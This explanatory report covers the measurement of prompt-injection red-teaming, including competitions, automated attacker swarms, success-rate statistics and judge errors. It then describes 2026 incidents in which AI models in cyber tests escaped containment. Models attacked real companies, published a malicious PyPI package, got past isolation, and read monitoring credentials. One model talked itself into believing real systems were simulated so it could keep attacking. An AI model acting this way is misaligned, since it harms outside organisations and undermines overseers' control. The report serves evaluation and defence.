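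The rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often real attacks will work. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a stranger normally can't, and Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off any extra filters. But participants could not build up an attack over several messages. The comparison between models is also not entirely fair, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used an extra reasoning step known as "thinking", while most of the models did not.

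A model's result also depends on the attacker. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts here, but in 8.0% when Anthropic tested the model in a browser with its own automated attacker, which combines techniques that have worked before. Improved safeguards reduced the rate to 1.4%.

Some of the organisers had a stake in the outcome. Gray Swan sells red-teaming tools, and Anthropic, which made the most robust model, proposed the competition and advised on its design. However, participants saw the models under random names, so they could not have favoured or targeted a particular company. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the US centre contributed to the methods of analysis, and that both CAISI and UK AISI received the full data.

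The competition's $40,000 in prizes works out at less than $5 per successful attack, excluding staff time and the cost of running the models. The top 50 participants were responsible for about 88% of the activity. One participant supplied a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that hired five experts would probably not have included that person.

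Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, most recently in August, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty in which people attack complete agent products. The bounty should show how much the filters and other software around a model help, which the earlier competition could not.

### Why more capable models were not always more robust

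Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Higher-scoring models were slightly harder to attack (correlation −0.31), but with so few models, a relationship this weak could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

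Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than its general ability. This makes sense because skill at chemistry, for example, doesn't help a model distinguish its user's instructions from those in a stranger's email. Developers have to train for that separately, and some have put more effort into it than others. A very capable model that follows every instruction it receives may carry out an attacker's instructions very well.

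Within a model family, where the training is presumably more alike, more capable models tended to be more robust. The three Claude models in the table follow this pattern. In later tests with saved attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer can therefore expect a new model to be more robust than its predecessor, but a general capability score isn't a good basis for choosing between companies.

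### Why attacks spread from strong models to weak ones

Those later tests reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model from Alibaba, succeeded on Opus, and only 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

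This is probably because many simple tricks work only on models that were never trained to resist them, and fail on better-trained ones. An attack that beats a well-trained model has to exploit a weakness that training did not fix. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, which weaker models share.

The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model for others, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Attacks also often failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the model where they had first worked.

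The maker of the office assistant should test it with attacks that have beaten the most robust models available. If the assistant runs on a weaker model, attackers may not need to study that model. The maker should also check where the attacks in a saved collection came from. Of the 2,679 in this one, 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Opus, so a model could resist nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to the few that matter most.

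Whether an attack transfers to other models also affects how safe it is to publish. Gray Swan released 95 attacks on the Qwen model that had not worked on any closed model, and reserved the more powerful ones for the government institutes and affected developers.

### Stronger automated attackers

By autumn 2026, saved attacks from the Gray Swan competitions had almost stopped working on the best models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

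Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker to check whether the problem had gone away. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Each agent may test 20 attacks per scenario, or 320 in total. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records someone's blood pressure when the user has asked to book a tutor. Most of these actions are harmless, so the target can't pass just by recognising dangerous actions.

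With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded in 34% of scenarios against another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested. It succeeded in 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99% against each of three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Weaker attackers did much worse. When Kurakin and colleagues counted only the first 150 attempts, three smaller Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, while Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against its own copy in 13% of scenarios. A company that tests its product with last year's attack model could therefore record no successful attacks even if a newer model could break the product.

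This conflicts with a rule of thumb in the systematic review, which is to use older models as attackers because newer ones tend to refuse to write attacks. Both can be right, because Kurakin and colleagues ran their Gemini models without safety classifiers and gave them mostly harmless goals, so refusals were unlikely. An outside red team may have to use a weaker model if the best available one refuses to help.

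The high success rates also don't apply directly to products on sale, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that sit outside the Gemini models. In a separate test with those defences on, a version of the swarm using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios. But that version had a weaker attack model and only 25 attempts, so the defences may not be the only reason for the low success rate.

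Most red teams can't use attackers of this quality. Researchers who build adaptive attackers usually withhold the code or the trained attack model for fear of misuse, so nobody else can rerun the attacks on new models. Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce only one open adaptive attacker, Meta's Prompt Siren, which succeeded in 2 of the same 80 scenarios.

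## What a red-team result measures

Nasr and colleagues measured an attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini of 0% with known attacks and 75% with adaptive search. Both figures are correct, because an attack success rate depends on the attacker and the test as well as the model. If a red team tells the maker of the office assistant that 2% of its attacks succeeded, the maker can't tell how worried to be without knowing what the team was trying to do and how hard it tried.

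### What to report with an attack success rate

The rate itself is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = attempts that reached the goal ÷ all attempts.

Two red teams can apply this formula honestly and still measure different things. One might count every hostile email as an attempt, while the other might send 50 emails in each scenario and count the scenario as a success if any of them worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing such results to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

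They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which testers must define before measuring it. The definition covers what counts as a success, which goals an attacker might have and how common each is, and what resources and information the attacker can use. They argue that jailbreak studies often skip this step and go straight from a vague idea of "safety" to a set of success rates.

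A report on the office assistant would need at least the following details.

| What to report | Example | How it affects the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A fake payroll file reaches an outside address | Some harmful actions are much easier to obtain than others |
| Scenarios | 100 ordinary tasks, such as summarising new messages | An attack may work during one task and fail during another |
| Attacker's budget | Two testers for a week, with an automated attacker and access to the logs | More time and information allow better attacks |
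| Number of tries | 50 emails per scenario, counting a success if any of them works | Persistence can raise the rate |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | An update can remove a weakness or add one |
| Defences | Injection filter on, approval of outgoing email off | A filter may stop attacks that the model would have followed |
| Judge | A program that checks the outside mailbox | A poor judge miscounts successes |

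A model's version number may not be enough to identify what was tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, for example because one company compresses it to save memory. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), NIST's centre, CAISI, ran the compressed version of this open model that Z.ai seems to offer customers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked properly.

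The same assessment shows how much a result depends on the goal. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved developing working exploits and had no openly malicious purpose. A report with only the first result would have made the safeguards look strong. The jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers less detailed, so a test that counted every answer as a success could overstate how much an attacker gained.

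Comparisons between companies need the same details. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, but a difference that large is probably real. However, the zero success rate against Anthropic's models applies only to those simple techniques.

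### The January 2025 hijacking study

NIST's work on these problems goes back to a January 2025 study of agent hijacking by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The study, now online as CAISI's *Technical Blog*, used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. An attack counts as a success if the agent completes the attacker's task while working on its user's.

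The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's results. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. The centre and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

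The 81% is more credible because it came from tasks that had been set aside, so the testers could not have tailored their attacks to them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might succeed without knowing much about the product.

The centre also found that the framework needed improvement. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding more serious attacks, such as making the agent run a program from an untrusted website or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out these attacks. NIST published the improved code as *AgentDojo-Inspect* so that other testers can build on it.

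The centre examined five attack tasks, with an average success rate of 57%, to show how an average can hide differences between tasks. The mildest task was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom for them. Both success rates and harm varied widely. Running a malicious script worked often and could enable many further attacks, so it deserved more attention than the average suggested. Stealing files worked less often, but that gave a company little reason to ignore it.

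The centre then tried each of the five attacks 25 times instead of once, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. These figures describe one two-year-old model, so they can't be used to judge current products. The questions about method still apply, and the effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to get wrong.

### How repeated tries change the rate

Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance p of success. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

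1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success and the attacker tries 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A company that treats a 2% success rate as negligible would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who can send 50 emails.

The calculation doesn't apply when every retry has the same outcome as the first attempt. Suppose the assistant leaks the payroll every time in two of 100 scenarios and never in the other 98. A test with one try per scenario again gives 2%, but so does a test with 50 tries per scenario. Most real systems probably fall between these extremes, as in the middle row below.

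| How the weakness is distributed | Rate with one try | Rate with 50 tries per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scenarios fail 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| Ten scenarios fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 10% |
| Two scenarios always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

Testers who know only the average therefore can't tell how much an attacker would gain by persisting. To find out, they have to repeat each scenario and record its results separately. If they can't do that, the formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who repeats the same attack, provided the tries within a scenario are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that limit.

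The January 2025 results also fall between the extremes. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 tries would fail less than once in a billion times. The actual success rate after 25 tries was 80%, so the agent must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they varied a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Across 100 harmful requests, the average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the spread of successes across requests changed a great deal. Two configurations with the same single-try success rate may therefore differ in how much an attacker gains from trying again.

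### What it means when every attack fails

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts on the assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

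The bound assumes that the 300 attempts are an independent random sample of the attacks the assistant will face. A team might instead have tried 30 emails in each of 10 scenarios. If all the emails in a scenario succeed or fail together, the team has only 10 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

A bigger problem is that attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the assistant send out the payroll every time. A random sample of 300 wordings has about a 97% chance of missing it. The 1% bound would still be correct, since a random wording succeeds only 0.01% of the time. But an attacker who finds the right wording will reuse it and succeed every time.

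The bound therefore doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, and a larger random sample wouldn't change that. A failed attack by a capable red team that could adapt is better evidence, but it doesn't give a probability that the assistant is secure, and readers can't interpret it without knowing the team's budget.

### How judges distort the rate

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real successes it labels as successes, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of failed attacks it labels as successes. When real successes are rare, even a small false-positive rate can greatly inflate the measured success rate.

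Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Judge reports a success | Judge reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real successes | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 real failures | 198 | 9,702 |

The judge flags 288 successes, but only 90 of them (about 31%) are real. The reported attack success rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

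If the team knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. But a small error in the false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the team believed that rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, it would calculate a true success rate of about 0.4%. When successes are this rare, having people check all 288 reported cases is safer, though it won't find the ten successes that the judge missed.

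Retries make the problem worse. Suppose a model never does anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses, independently each time. Over 50 tries, there is a 64% chance that the judge flags at least one response. A test that counts any success in 50 tries could therefore give a safe model a 64% attack success rate, the same as a model that fails 2% of the time would get with an accurate judge.

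*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich and Canadian institutions ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, then compared human labels of 6,642 responses with the verdicts of four automated judges. Overall, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at the same request, and much of its apparent success came from false positives.

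For that result, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample excluded the plain refusals that any judge should recognise. The four judges would presumably have been right much more often on a full set of responses. But a reported success rate consists entirely of flagged responses, which are the kind the judges found hard to classify.

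The people who labelled the responses counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the malicious code would not have run. That is a sensible way to test whether a model refuses, but it would exaggerate the danger to a hospital's network.

An attack's success is easier to judge when its goal is a specific action. A simple program can check, without interpreting any text, whether the fake payroll arrived in the outside mailbox. Deciding whether advice would help someone break into computer systems is harder, so the team should publish how often the automated judge agreed with people on a sample from the same test. A judge that did well on one model's answers may do badly on another's, or on the strange text that some attacks produce.

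### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST has addressed several of these issues in its guidance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for measuring what a model can do. The January 2026 draft NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI, but also for buyers. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's updates did not include a final version.

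Under the draft, evaluators would first decide what they want to know and then check that a benchmark can measure it. They would balance the cost of a test against its realism and the need to compare models fairly, record the settings, and look for bugs. They would report the uncertainty of the results, share details of individual questions as well as averages, and avoid claims beyond the evidence. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

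In February 2026, NIST published the more mathematical AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions that someone could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already treated questions as a sample from a larger population.

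The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy, because the evaluator might have happened to choose easy or hard questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that one model can be significantly better than another on a benchmark without being significantly better at that kind of question in general, which is what a buyer usually cares about.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering *generalized linear mixed models*, a standard method in other sciences that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, if p is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly,

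log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question.

The method is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each AI model while treating question difficulties as random draws from a larger population. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from ordinary averages, but had narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on additional assumptions about the data, and evaluators have to check that those assumptions are reasonable.

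The method can also show whether a model's errors come from certain questions or from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading tables and one on spotting logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each fallacy question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. The same distinction separates an assistant that always leaks the payroll in two scenarios from one that occasionally leaks it in all of them.

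### Reliability as well as accuracy

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers who study AI agents wanted NIST to give this distinction more weight. They point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, its developer can fix those failures or keep the agent away from those tasks, but if it fails on different tasks in each run, nobody knows which one will go wrong next.

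A single run can't distinguish these agents. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled a broken connection well but could fail when someone worded the same request differently.

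The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks. They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

In security, the argument that predictable failures are easier to manage holds if the developer finds the failure first. If an attacker finds it first, a predictable failure is the most useful kind to them, because the attack works every time. An unpredictable failure may take many attempts to exploit, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

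Five runs per task are also too few to detect rare attacks reliably. An attack that works 2% of the time has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, and a tester would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Five runs can usually show that an agent with a 70% chance of success is inconsistent, since there is an 83% chance that they will include both a success and a failure.

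The comment's advice on severity is easier to apply to security. The Princeton University researchers recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the range of severity along with the average, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. When they used transcripts to check agents' actions in a customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violation was making wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

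### Which lessons carry over to attackers

Much of the advice in the two NIST documents is useful to a red team, although neither is a method for red teaming. Recording the results of each scenario shows where the assistant is weak, and keeping the logs lets someone else check the judge. Testers should also read some transcripts themselves, because a model may find a loophole in the test or show signs of recognising that it is being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting such signs, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

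Generalized accuracy carries over only partly to red teaming. The tasks that employees give the office assistant form a population, so a red team could take a random sample from the company's records and estimate how often a particular attack would succeed across ordinary office work. But there is no comparable population of future attacks to sample, because attackers will choose whatever works. A confidence interval can therefore account for the choice of tasks but not for the much larger uncertainty about the attacker.

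Red-team comparisons between models are fairer when the attacker has the same budget against each model and the attacks can differ. The judge and the definition of success should stay the same. Giving every model the same attacks, as evaluators normally do with benchmark questions, favours a model whose developer has already trained it on those attacks.

Testers who try many attacks and keep the best also risk mistaking luck for effectiveness. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 2%, and a team tries each one 50 times. There is about a 92% chance that at least one will score 6% or more, and a team that reports that score will be reporting at least triple the attack's true success rate. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. The international network calls not separating the data one of the most common and consequential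 mistakes in tuning an evaluation, and suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final result.

CAISI followed this approach with GLM-5.2. It tried 31 public hijacking attacks on development scenarios, chose the best one for each combination of model, attacker's task and route, and then measured the chosen attacks on a separate test set. The test covered four attackers' tasks and three routes: emails, calendar events and documents. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

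The centre also used an automated attacker that developed new attacks for each model, and plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of attacks tried. It repeated the process five times to show how much the results varied. GLM-5.2 held out for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. A buyer can learn more from such a curve than from a single rate, because it shows how quickly the success rate rises as the attacker keeps trying. But this part of the assessment covered only one task for the attacker and one route, so the ranking might differ for an attacker with another goal.

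## Keeping tests from harming outsiders

Testers who measure a model's hacking ability tell it to break into a target, and they often switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse. They therefore depend on containment, the controls that keep the model inside the practice network. If that network has an unnoticed internet connection, the model can follow the same instructions and use the same skills to attack a real hospital or bank.

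Designers add realistic details to cyber ranges so that the results apply to real networks, but this leaves a model with fewer clues that it has strayed outside the range. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two more reasons to expect models to stray. Cyber tests favour models that are persistent and creative in working around obstacles, and testers run the tests many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear eventually.

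In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into real organisations' systems during security tests.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. All of them happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model to find out what it can do and which safeguards it needs. An outside company, Irregular, built the tests in all four cases. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

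| Model | What it did | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task | Break-ins at third parties |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a similar name to the fictional target, in four separate runs | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
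| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets | A break-in at one company, which the model ended when it recognised that the target was real |

The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026 and the others in April or later. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of them at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching old test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic found three incidents the next day and notified the affected companies on 27 July. The two companies it first reached had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour.

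The January incident came to light only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The July search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had reached a real organisation, about one in 23,500. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, so small samples are a poor way to find failures this rare.

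### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can carry out complex cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals. The models searched for the answers to the test instead of solving it as intended.

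OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. It adds that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect it.

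OpenAI later found that the incident had affected more outside organisations than it first reported. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) says the models also reached customer environments at other AI infrastructure services.

In response, OpenAI tightened network and access controls across its research systems, added regular automated security tests, expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought and centralised its incident response.

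### Meta, Google and the British institute

On 8 August 2026, NPR reported that Meta's AI had breached an outside company during a security test. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Johnson says many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic's scan doesn't support a figure that high for its own models, but it didn't cover other companies, and it relied on Claude to review the transcripts that a simpler filter had flagged.

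On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. As Anthropic points out, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Operator error and model behaviour

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). There was plenty of evidence of operator error. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs in real time. The prompts didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. In at least two of the tests, the model had trouble reaching its intended target, which gave it a reason to look elsewhere.

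By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also misbehaved. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them. Investigators had since rerun the models from particular points in the transcripts, changing the evidence to test whether the models would act differently.

The results for Mythos 5 were the most worrying. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed the year 2026. When investigators added stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model shown the same computer output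 without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to when doing so would have meant giving up the task.

Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the test included it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a clearer prompt might well have prevented this incident. The internal research model stopped its attack of its own accord, which Anthropic at first found encouraging, but in most of the reruns it continued.

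Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the ranges had been sealed as intended. The open connection doesn't excuse what the models did, since a human tester who noticed the same signs would be expected to stop and ask. In OpenAI's case, the test environment did have a barrier, and the models got past it.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

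Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the real incidents in its training. In a separate experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where the model could earn rewards by cheating. That model broke out of a simulated test range and attacked simulated outside companies, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

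All of this evidence comes from a company investigating its own products. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

### How Anthropic changed its tests

Anthropic paused its cyber tests and moved the riskiest of those it runs itself to stronger isolation. It also built a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape. When the classifier finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

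Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a test range with no internet access by default, and to verify this before each evaluation. It also asks testers to confirm that the challenge has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the range.

The prompt's wording also matters. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a model discovers a working connection. A model that was told it has no access and then finds a connection may conclude, as Mythos 5 did, that the connection must be part of the simulation.

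Before a test begins, the model should also try to escape from the range under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test is itself risky, so Anthropic recommends running it without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox (an isolated computing environment). For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

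### The October 2026 key practices

In October 2026, NIST's centre CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines two kinds of event.

A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

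If the office assistant emails the payroll to a stranger because of instructions the stranger hid in an email, an attacker directed the action and it is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the assistant decides by itself that sending the payroll is the quickest way to finish a task, it is a control incident. A control incident does not have to harm anyone outside the organisation. NSA (2026) describes the term more narrowly in its press release, as covering significant actions "with real-world impacts", so anyone counting incidents should use the definition in the guidance itself.

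The new category fills a gap that companies had complained about. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

The definition of a control incident includes implicit policies as well as explicit ones, and the agencies give exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example. On that reading, all four of Anthropic's incidents count, although Anthropic could argue that they don't because it had told the models to attack and had set no limits on where.

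The practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | How they apply to the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond | Anthropic's ranges had open internet access and its prompts set no scope |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody intervened |
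| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity | Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Anthropic resumed testing after adding new controls |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly | Anthropic notified the first three companies three days after finding the incidents, and the public three days later |

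Preparation would have made the most difference. The agencies recommend limiting network access to an approved list where possible and routing any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Either measure, if properly checked, should have prevented Anthropic's incidents or exposed them early. Giving agents clear instructions about the scope of the task would probably also have helped with Opus 4.7, but perhaps not with Mythos 5.

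OpenAI already had controls to isolate its models, so advice to install some would not have been enough. The advice to design security assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and to attack the controls before relying on them, is more relevant to its case. Limiting agents' access to what their task requires might also have kept them from reaching the 956 secrets. The near-miss category could have helped as well, if it had led OpenAI to act on the warning signs that Axios reports the company saw weeks before the breach.

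An approved list might have been too restrictive for the British test, where internet access was deliberate. The institute would then have had to rely more on a clear scope, live monitoring and a quick way to stop the model.

Validating monitors is important because many of them are AI models. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions during a run reliably caught this behaviour. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks where network traffic is going would be harder to mislead.

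Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying only on AI to monitor and restrain models. The passage he quotes is about who should attack the controls before they go into use, which is a slightly different question. The agencies recommend both people and AI for these attacks, and would use AI only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

### Whether the guidance neglects victims

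The guidance does address victims, although Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves them dangerously exposed. One of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and the guidance also advises organisations to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents and share information. An organisation that followed both recommendations would tell its victims what had happened and have someone ready to answer them.

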